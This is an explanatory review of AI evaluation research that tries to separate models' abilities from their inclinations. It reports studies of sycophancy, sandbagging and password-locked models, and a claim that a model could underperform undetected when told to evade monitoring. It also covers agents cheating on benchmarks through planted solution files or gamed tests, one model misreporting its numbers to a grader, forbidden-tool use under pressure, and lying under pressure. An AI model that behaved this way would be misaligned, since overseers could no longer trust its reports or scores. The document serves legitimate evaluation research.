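Opus 5 hardly distinguished between the user and a reliable source, so it missed many corrections. A test that looked only at the user's suggestions would not show this, and Opus 5 would appear far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5. As with refusals, the gap between how often a model changes its answer for each source reflects judgement, and the overall level of the two rates reflects a threshold. Opus 5 mostly has a higher threshold. Sonnet 5 distinguishes more sharply between sources but gives way to users much too easily.

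To test whether the link is causal, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of parameters to zero in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose the parameters using only examples of sycophancy, and avoided those that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new kinds of pressure, and general performance stayed close to the original. The models also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, including when those sources would have corrected a mistake.

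The researchers then chose 1,000 parameters again, this time using only examples of updating on reliable sources. About a third of these had also been selected for sycophancy. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, 70% to 85% of the parameters were the same. The two behaviours therefore share a substantial proportion of their parameters, though apparently less than half. This fits well with the researchers' account of sycophancy as updating that gives the user too much weight, as long as the account allows for whatever the remaining parameters do.

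### Praise and the GPT-4o update

The updating account applies to questions with a correct answer. It explains much less when a model tells a user that a poor business plan is brilliant, because the model isn't updating on any claim. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that such flattery shares a mechanism with factual sycophancy. This is consistent with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding of a separate direction for praise.

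Measuring one kind of sycophancy can mislead people about another. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point to two benchmarks, one of which ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model and the other as the least. The first tests whether models give up correct answers, and the second tests how they respond to people who ask for personal advice. Of the 70 papers in their review, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual errors and only 12 covered open praise.

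The best-known case of sycophancy in a product was mostly a matter of inclination. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

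OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had already found that people, and the automated models that stand in for them during training, give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user.

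GPT-4o's flattery after an update is strong evidence of an inclination. The model did not need to lose any knowledge to start flattering people, and changing its instructions reduced the behaviour within hours. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, so the episode is not a clean experiment.

OpenAI's checks before the release were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. The company tested mathematics, coding and chat performance, and it let a small number of users try the new version. They liked it, as people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because the users had liked it. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

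### How far the mixture comes apart

With factual questions, an assessor can often divide the blame for sycophancy well enough to choose a remedy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly every time it is asked. The assessor then adds a claim that a wrong answer is right (the figures are invented):

| Who makes the claim | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The user, with no stated record | 40 |
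| The user, right on 60% of similar questions | 15 |
| A stranger, right on 60% of similar questions | 5 |

A model this sure of its answers should not change any of them to match a source that is right 60% of the time. Twenty-five of the 40 changes disappear when the model learns the user's record, so they probably came from overestimating the user. Ten more depend on the speaker being the user, which suggests an inclination to agree. The last five would have happened with any speaker, which suggests that the model gives too much weight to claims in general. The developer could address the first group by training the model to judge users' reliability better, and the second by changing what the training rewards.

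The sentence about the user's record might have acted only as a warning to be careful. To check, the assessor can raise the stated record to 99%. This should make the model change more of its answers if it uses the information, but not if it treats the sentence as a warning.

The last five changes are the hardest to classify, because giving every claim too much weight is both a failure of judgement and a tendency that training could strengthen or weaken. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that this mixed component is large in current models, which would explain why attempts to remove the inclination so often damage the ability.

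An assessor has fewer ways to separate skill, inclination and reasonable updating when the model praises a user's work, because there is no correct answer to confirm and no track record to state. The assessor can still give the model the same essay twice, once as the user's work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. If the comments are much warmer when the essay is presented as the user's, the quality of the writing can't explain the difference.

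## Judging abilities that appear only under some prompts or training

A model that fails a test under a plain request may pass it with a new prompt, a different harness or a round of fine-tuning. The assessor then has to decide whether the change revealed an existing ability or created a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that this matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out an existing ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more of both. Before the change, a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical scores.

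A new prompt or further training often adds part of an ability and draws out a part the model already had. Suppose a model can't translate a rare language until someone pastes a grammar and a dictionary into the prompt. The prompt supplied information about the language, but the model already had the skill of working from a grammar.

When a prompt or further training brings out an ability, an assessor can estimate how much of it the model already had by working out how much the addition could have contributed. Say ten worked examples raise a model's score on 200 questions about tax law from 30% to 80%. Ten examples can't contain the rules for 200 questions, so the model probably had most of the knowledge already. The assessor can then give the same examples to a similar model whose training data left out tax law. If that model rises from 30% to 40%, about ten of the first model's fifty points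 may come from things any model could learn from the examples, such as the expected form of the answer.

### What each method of elicitation can show

The methods below run from those that can add least to those that can add most.

| Method | If the model now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the request | It had the ability, unless the new wording contains a hint | Almost nothing follows |
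| Add worked examples, or write the start of the reply | It probably had the ability, if the examples don't cover the test questions | The form of the answer was not the only obstacle |
| Allow longer working or more attempts | It can reach the answer, though perhaps not reliably | The ability is weak, absent or blocked by something else |
| Add tools or memory | The model and the software have the ability together | The missing part lies elsewhere |
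| Use a version without refusal training or filters | The usual version declined or a filter intervened | Refusal was not the only obstacle |
| Fine-tune on a few examples | Most of the ability was probably there | The ability is absent or well hidden |
| Fine-tune heavily on the task | Training may have created the ability | This is good evidence of inability, if the training was competent |

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has any ability it shows reliably with a prompt or a harness. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so strictly speaking it produces a different model, and an ability that appears only afterward doesn't count as the original's. This is too generous to a model that translates using a grammar pasted into its prompt, and too strict about one that starts answering after fine-tuning on only three examples. The amount of help a model needs is a better guide than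 whether the help comes through the prompt or the parameters.

People who test models for dangerous abilities usually do much more than rephrase the prompt. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches. In the first, the developer writes prompts and software for a "helpful-only" model, a version that complies with requests the public version would decline. This is convenient because the developer can use the same model to evaluate many abilities. In the second, the developer fine-tunes a model on the particular dangerous task.

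Testing a different version of a model can change the result completely. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same parameters but different safeguards. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full production safeguards refused the requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening. An early version without the external filters rarely refused them. From the production results alone, an assessor could have learned nothing about what the model could do or how little the model itself contributed to the refusals. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

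### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compresses long conversations.

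Those two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

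The second harness gives Astra its own earlier reasoning but no new information about the games. The understanding of the rules therefore came from the model, and it is fair to say that the harness revealed the ability. Higher spending does not explain the result, because at maximum effort the run with preserved reasoning cost about $17,000, while the run with only notes cost about $26,000.

But the lower score also reflects a real weakness in Astra's note-taking. When Astra could keep only its notes, it had to choose which details it would need later, and it often chose badly or left something out. This is an extra task demand if the claim is about whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules, but it is part of the ability in question if the claim is about whether Astra can manage a long project from its own written records. From low effort upwards, more reasoning narrowed the gap, so reasoning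 seems to make up for some of the lost memory.

ARC Prize now reports both results. The one from the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

A third harness let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a navigation program, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. Astra came up with these programs itself, but the computer carried them out without error. This is similar to the case of the models that could program the Tower of Hanoi but lost track when they listed the moves. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no such help.

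### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

An assessor who fails to elicit an ability from an ordinary model can't tell whether the ability is missing or the method was too weak. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by fine-tuning models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers can measure the full ability with the password, then test how much of it each elicitation method recovers without the password.

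Suppose a locked model scores 70% with the password and 30% without it. Without the password, better prompting raises the score to 40%, and fine-tuning raises it to 68%. Prompting recovers 10 of the 40 hidden points, or 25%, and fine-tuning recovers 38, or 95%. This calculation assumes that the password contains no hint about the task, because a hint could itself explain the higher score.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared methods for recovering abilities from models like these. To make the abilities harder to recover, they also trained some models with "circuit-breaking", which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen material. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, many methods worked on the ordinary locked models, and combinations worked better. The circuit-broken models were somewhat harder to unlock. On open-ended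 programming problems, only fine-tuning and anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests it would otherwise decline, recovered the circuit-broken models' abilities. *The Elicitation Game* ranks fine-tuning first overall. Giving the model worked examples or writing the start of its reply did reasonably well, but pushing its internal activity along a direction was ineffective.

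A model can show its knowledge on a multiple-choice question by producing one correct letter, but a program it writes has to be correct throughout. A method of eliciting abilities that looks adequate on multiple-choice questions may therefore miss much of what the model can do in programming. This should worry anyone who tests mainly with multiple-choice questions.

Ordinary training can also hide an ability unintentionally. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied tasks that follow exact rules, which makes it easier to trace what a model has learned. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made them look different, and further training on a related task revived a wrapped ability after only a few updates. They warn that a company could accidentally remove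 a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose.

So when a score recovers quickly after fine-tuning, the model probably had the ability before. This is less certain for models that nobody locked on purpose. Researchers trained the lock directly into the locked models, and such a lock may be easier to undo than whatever might hide an ability in other models.

### Measuring how little training is enough

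If a tiny amount of training produces a large improvement, the training can't have supplied much of what the model needed. Researchers have tried to quantify this by counting the parameters that training changes or measuring the information it adds.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) takes the first approach. The researchers compared base models with fully fine-tuned versions, then trained only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the difference in performance, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If full fine-tuning raises a score from 40% to 80%, the smaller set would raise it to at most 60% and the larger set to 78%. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

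If each parameter holds 16 bits, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. Listing the answers to 1,000 questions with four options each takes 2,000 bits, so training 100 parameters could not have stored the answers. Ten thousand parameters hold up to 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, enough for several pages of rules. Closing half of the gap with 100 parameters is therefore better evidence of an existing ability than closing 95% of it with 10,000. Part of the gap probably has little to do with ability, since base models don't reliably answer questions.

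Donoway and colleagues count information instead. Suppose a model sees training examples one at a time and has to predict each answer before learning from it. If it gives the correct answer a probability of p, the cost is −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. Excess description length adds up how much worse the model does on each of the n examples than the fully trained model does on new ones:

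$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L<sub>test</sub> is the final model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two hypothetical models, C and D, are each trained on 1,000 questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish at 0.2 bits, which means giving the right option a probability of about 87%. Model C's losses on the first four questions are 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 bits, and its loss on every later question is 0.2. Its excess over the final loss is therefore 1.8 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 3.2 bits in total. Model D improves steadily over all 1,000 questions, so its excess falls from 1.8 bits to 0 and averages 0.9, for a total of about 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but Model D absorbed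 almost 300 times as much information. Training probably revealed an ability Model C already had and taught Model D a new one.

A small total can mislead in two ways. First, training on random answers also produces a value near zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new questions, so the assessor has to check that performance on new questions improved. Second, a single example can teach the model a fact it lacked. If a cipher has 1,024 possible keys, one decoded message may be enough to identify the right one. A model that fails before seeing the message and succeeds afterwards already knew how to apply a key, but not which key to use. The measure is therefore better evidence about general skills than about particular facts.

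The total depends on the order of the examples and the training method, so comparisons between models make sense only when both stay the same.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model often succeeds occasionally before training. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had hundreds. The researchers concluded that training had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, without adding new ones.

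If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Two invented problems show how a base model can overtake its trained version:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, success per attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Problem 2, success per attempt | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average with 1 attempt | 1.25% | 30% |
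| Average with 256 attempts | 86% | 50% |

Training has made the model far better at the first problem and has removed the unusual approach that occasionally solved the second.

A model can also succeed in one of many attempts by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has about a 23% chance of producing it at least once in 256 attempts. So the assessor has to check the working as well as the answer before crediting the base model with the ability.

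Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia disagreed with the general conclusion. They trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model never solved in any number of attempts. By contrast, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues altered a base model's internal activity at selected points while it worked through problems, and recovered much of a reasoning model's advantage without changing any parameters. This suggests that the base model could already perform the individual steps of reasoning, and that training mostly taught it when to use them.

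Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score even when the rewards carry no information. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematical version of the Qwen2.5 model with random rewards, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn one. Its score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. The model had often reasoned by writing computer code before the training, and it did so even more afterwards. The training therefore seems to have strengthened a habit that already worked. The same treatment did little for most models from other families, so the result may be more informative about Qwen than about reinforcement learning in general.

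*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. An assessor who tries this has to watch for information that enters by another route. For example, saving 1,024 versions of a model during training and keeping the one with the best test score can add at most log<sub>2</sub> 1,024, or 10 bits, of information, even if every reward was random. That is too little to teach mathematics, but the chosen version may have scored well partly by luck, so the assessor should test it again on new questions.

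Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. If an ability requires reliable success, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time lacks it, and training that raises the rate to 60% creates it. If any success counts, the model already had the ability and training only revealed it. For someone assessing misuse, the answer depends on whether the user can recognise a correct solution. A user who can check solutions automatically can run the base model 256 times and keep one that works, while a user who can't check them gains almost nothing from a model that is right 2% of the time.

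These experiments mostly used small open models and modest amounts of training, so they can't show what much longer training adds to the leading models of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its reasoning models as learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Even if the base model could already do each of these things, a model that reliably combines them can finish work that the base model would almost never finish.

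### What an auditor can infer about sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging. One team produced five models for the final game. Two were password-locked and underperformed on at least one test. The other three were benign, although some had distracting habits such as switching languages. A second team received the models and their scores without knowing how the first team had trained them.

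The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three benign models. They then had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. They identified the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

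With only five models, the final result doesn't show that the auditors were worse than guessing, because flipping a coin for each model would give two or fewer correct classifications half of the time. But an auditor who labelled every model benign without investigating would have got three right.

Training was still the most useful method. One correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagger, but training sometimes raised the scores of benign models too. A demonstration can show a model the expected format or an approach it would not otherwise have used, and neither means the model was sandbagging.

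Suppose 10 of 100 models sandbag, and training on one demonstration raises the scores of all 10. It also raises the scores of 30% of the other 90, which is 27 models. Only 10 of the 37 models that improve, or 27%, were sandbagging. A higher score therefore raises the probability of sandbagging from 10% to 27%, which still leaves it unlikely. (The figures are invented, and the study is too small to supply real ones.) An auditor can make this inference more reliable by using the same demonstration to train a similar model that is known to be benign. If both models improve by eight points, sandbagging is a poor explanation for the suspect model's gain.

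Failure to restore the score is also inconclusive. Neither anti-refusal training nor demonstrations from other tests removed the sandbagging, although anti-refusal training had worked in Hofstätter and colleagues' experiments. An auditor therefore needs correct answers to the task being tested. Taylor and colleagues could get these from a stronger model, but an auditor of the most capable model can't, and for some tasks human experts may not be able to supply them either.

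The researchers did not allow benign models in the game to score more than five points below the models they came from. They explain that they would not have needed this rule if current methods could reliably confirm that a model had lost an ability. Without such a method, the referee, like the auditors, might be unable to tell a model that had forgotten something from one that had learned to hide it.

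Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train the model on the task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not an auditor has found it. This is enough for someone who only needs to know how capable the model is, because the score after training is the relevant one whatever caused the earlier score. But a developer can't tell from the result whether the model was concealing anything. This matters in practice because OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could underperform in evaluations without being detected.

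### Scores below chance

An auditor can also look for scores well below chance, as clinicians do when they check for effort. On 92 questions with two options each, guessing gives 46 correct answers on average. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{92 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 4.8$$

Two standard deviations below 46 is 36.4, so a score of 36 or lower is suspiciously low. Guessing would produce a score that low about 2.4% of the time. The test works best on a model chosen in advance, because if 19 models guess independently, the chance that at least one scores 36 or lower is about 37%.

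The number 92 comes from a benchmark of research judgement in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Models have to pick which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher preferred. The researchers themselves agreed with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. Of 19 models, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The lowest score was about 41%, or roughly 38 correct answers out of 92, which is within the range expected from guessing.

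When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Any score of 45 or lower is below chance, so the exact score matters. Guessing could easily produce a 40, but it would be unlikely to produce 36 or lower if the 92 pairs were independent.

The 92 pairs are not independent. Baig and colleagues built them from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one proposal can get up to ten answers wrong. If the pairs contain only as much information as 46 independent ones, the threshold falls from 36 to about 32. Each result is also averaged over both orders in which the model sees the two proposals, so a model that always picks the first one scores exactly 50%.

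Even a score well below these thresholds would not show sandbagging. The correct answers in TASTE are the researchers' preferences, and a model whose own taste consistently differs from theirs could score that low without knowing which proposals they preferred, which a sandbagger would have to know.

Fable 5, for example, scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would produce a score that low less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues' explanation doesn't involve concealment. They say models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, although judges are instructed not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose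 by 17 percentage points.

The same edit would be a sensible first check on a newer model that scored below chance. If its accuracy rises without the question, it was probably judging by a different standard. The assessor can also ask the model which proposals it prefers and, separately, which it predicts the researchers prefer. A model that predicts the researchers' preferences well but prefers the other proposals has the ability that TASTE is meant to measure, though its ordinary score doesn't reflect it.

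A low score is also not good evidence that a model lacks research judgement in general. Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the maximum, so effort alone can move a result from below chance to above it. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers, who spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

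*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of research judgement and found much stronger performance. Models designed a series of experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the strongest human attempts and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Models in *TasteVal* can learn from each experiment and are scored on what they achieve, whereas in TASTE they have one chance to match somebody else's opinion.

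## Measuring inclinations that depend on the situation and on ability

A model that rarely misbehaves in a test, for example by cheating, may have declined the opportunities or failed to notice them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools) cheat on ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

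Each model attempts the test's 25 scenarios five times, for about 125 runs, so Astra's 0.8% is roughly one run. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of models with similar scores is therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

A high rate is also ambiguous. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. It may have known the file was in use and deleted it anyway, or it may not have checked.

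### Noticing a shortcut and taking it

To cheat deliberately, a model has to notice a shortcut and then take it:

$$P(\text{cheats}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{takes it} \mid \text{notices})$$

Two invented models can have the same rate for opposite reasons:

| | Notices a shortcut | Takes it when noticed | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 80% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Model F | 4% | 50% | 2% |

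If an upgrade lets Model F notice as many shortcuts as Model E does, Model F will cheat in 40% of runs even though its inclination to cheat has not changed.

An assessor can separate the two readings by running the same tasks again and telling the model to find a shortcut. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes such an audit, in which three leading models looked for ways to cheat on 1,860 tasks and found them in 409 (22%). Suppose a model cheats on 5% of such tasks when nobody has asked it to. If all of those cases fall within the 22%, it cheats on about 23% of the tasks with a known shortcut.

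A model that is looking for shortcuts will find more of them than it would during ordinary work, so a test that has it look for them gives an upper limit on how many it would otherwise notice. Asking the model afterwards what it noticed is unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models did not consistently acknowledge their own attempts to cheat when asked about them.

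Another approach is to make the shortcut hard to miss. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder called "admin" to each of 89 programming tasks. It contained the reference solution and the tests that would mark the work, and software logged every access to them. Five models attempted the tasks with no warning and with four increasingly specific ones. The table shows how often they used the planted files:

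| | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be a leak" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

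The column headings paraphrase the warnings. The last warning names the folder, so a model that stays out of it can't have simply failed to notice it. The zeros in that column are good evidence that three of the models will leave a shortcut alone when told to. The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. The paper describes a notice in the folder as indicating that agents should not explore it, but the notice's text, as printed in the paper, only explains what the files are for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user that it had matched its solution to them, and offered to start again without them. The benchmark counts this as cheating, though many users would be satisfied with how the model handled it.

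Gemini 3.1 Pro used the files 12 percentage points more often after the vaguest warning than with no warning. The warning may have pointed it to the shortcut, but the rise could also be chance, since each condition had fewer than 90 runs.

Roth and colleagues found that agents cheated more on harder tasks. A model that can easily do the work has less reason to open the folder, so a more capable model may look more honest without being any more reluctant to cheat.

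Rankings also change from one kind of cheating to another, so a single score can't measure a general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. On one, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by writing code to game them, all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On the other, none cheated on more than 2%. GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on the contradictory tests.

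The evaluator's skill also matters, because a score includes only the cheating that someone detects. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its figures show what its detection tool found rather than how a model behaves in absolute terms. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes nearly dismissing some correct detections. An automatic grader had marked several of Claude Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work made the grader look wrong. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported.

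Undetected cheating also distorts tests of ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own software.

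### Giving every model the same dangerous tools

A model that doesn't know how to break into a computer will never do so, whatever its inclinations. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) therefore supplies the ability. Each of its 979 scenarios gives a model a job and two simulated tools, either of which could finish it. One tool is safe, and the other does something dangerous, such as taking over a system without permission. The standing instructions forbid using the dangerous tool and describe the damage it would do.

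The safe tool always fails, with an error message indicating a fault in the software behind the tool rather than a mistake by the model. The model then receives up to twelve messages that apply one of six kinds of increasing pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or the threat of replacement. If the model uses the dangerous tool at any point, the scenario counts as a failure.

Across twelve models, the average failure rate was 18.6% before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 79.0%. When the researchers gave the dangerous tools harmless-sounding names, the average rose to 64.2%. For o4-mini, renaming the tools raised the rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, although nothing else about the tools or the warnings changed. The models failed even though they understood the rule. When asked directly, they said in more than 99% of cases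 that the dangerous tool was forbidden.

The score still partly reflects ability. To use the safe tool, a model may have to collect information with other tools and enter it correctly, while the dangerous tool needs no input. Both tools lead to the same result, so a weak model might turn to the dangerous one after failing to operate the safe one. An assessor could check for this by making both tools equally complicated.

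The comparison before and after pressure has another problem. The score without pressure covers one stage of the conversation, while the final score covers thirteen, so models have more chances to fail as well as more pressure. The last column below shows how often a model would fail at least once in thirteen independent stages if its rate never rose above the one without pressure:

| | No pressure | By the end | Thirteen stages at the no-pressure rate |
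|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash did clearly worse than repetition alone could explain. The stages are not fully independent, since a model that resists once in a scenario is probably more likely to resist again, so the last column overstates the effect of repetition. But we can't tell from the published comparison how much of the increase comes from pressure. A fair control would send twelve further messages without pressure, much as a sycophancy test includes a version of the question with no opinion attached.

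Sehwag and colleagues also report a correlation of only about 0.10 between propensity and a general measure of capability, and conclude that the two are largely separate. With twelve models, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the data don't rule out a substantial positive or negative correlation.

Ability can affect the measurement even in everyday choices. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) describes a test in which 25 models advised users on situations such as a dispute at work. Each situation had two reasonable courses of action, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Where people largely agreed on the better course, many models with fewer than 25 billion parameters chose it at close to the chance rate. A small model's middling score may therefore mean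 that it can't identify which action suits the situation, rather than that it has a moderate temperament. (The same problem arises with the ideal-band model when poor arithmetic looks like a taste for risk.) Asking the models about themselves does not solve this, because they often described themselves as unimpulsive and then recommended impulsive actions.

### Recording a model's belief before testing its honesty

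A false statement can be a mistake or a lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate the two by first asking a model about a fact in several neutral ways and treating a consistent answer as its belief. In a separate conversation, they pressure the model to say something else. In one example, it plays a public relations assistant for the organiser of the Fyre Festival, a notorious fraud, and is asked whether customers were scammed. The model's statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the earlier answer, whether or not that answer was true.

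Judging honesty by whether a model's statements match its beliefs, rather than the facts, removes the most obvious influence of ability. Suppose a model believes that Canberra is the capital of New Zealand. It counts as honest if it repeats this under pressure, and as lying if pressure leads it to name Wellington, even though Wellington is correct.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. None was honest in more than 46% of cases, and Grok 2 lied in 63%. The remaining cases include evasive replies. Larger models answered the neutral questions more accurately but were no more honest under pressure. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted their greater knowledge as greater truthfulness.

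Knowledge can still affect the rate of lying, because a model can contradict a belief only if it has one. Suppose two models each lie on 60% of the questions where they have a stable belief. The first has stable beliefs on 90% of all questions and the second on 50%. The first then lies on 54% of all questions and the second on 30%, though they are equally inclined to lie. The rate among questions with a stable belief is therefore better for comparing models.

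The ability to follow instructions also affects the score. A weak model may tell the truth because it loses track of its role and what it was supposed to conceal, while a better model stays in character and lies. The benchmark therefore partly measures willingness to play an assigned role. That willingness matters to anyone who plans to deploy a model with such instructions, but it is weaker evidence that the model would lie on its own initiative.

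### Counting attempts to manipulate separately from their effects

An evaluator studying persuasion can measure both the techniques a model uses and how the listener responds. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does both. More than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India took part in experiments on public policy, finance and health, most of them by talking to a model. The researchers counted how often the model's replies used manipulative techniques, such as playing on fear or guilt, and called this its propensity. They measured its efficacy by how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, compared with those of people who read ordinary information instead.

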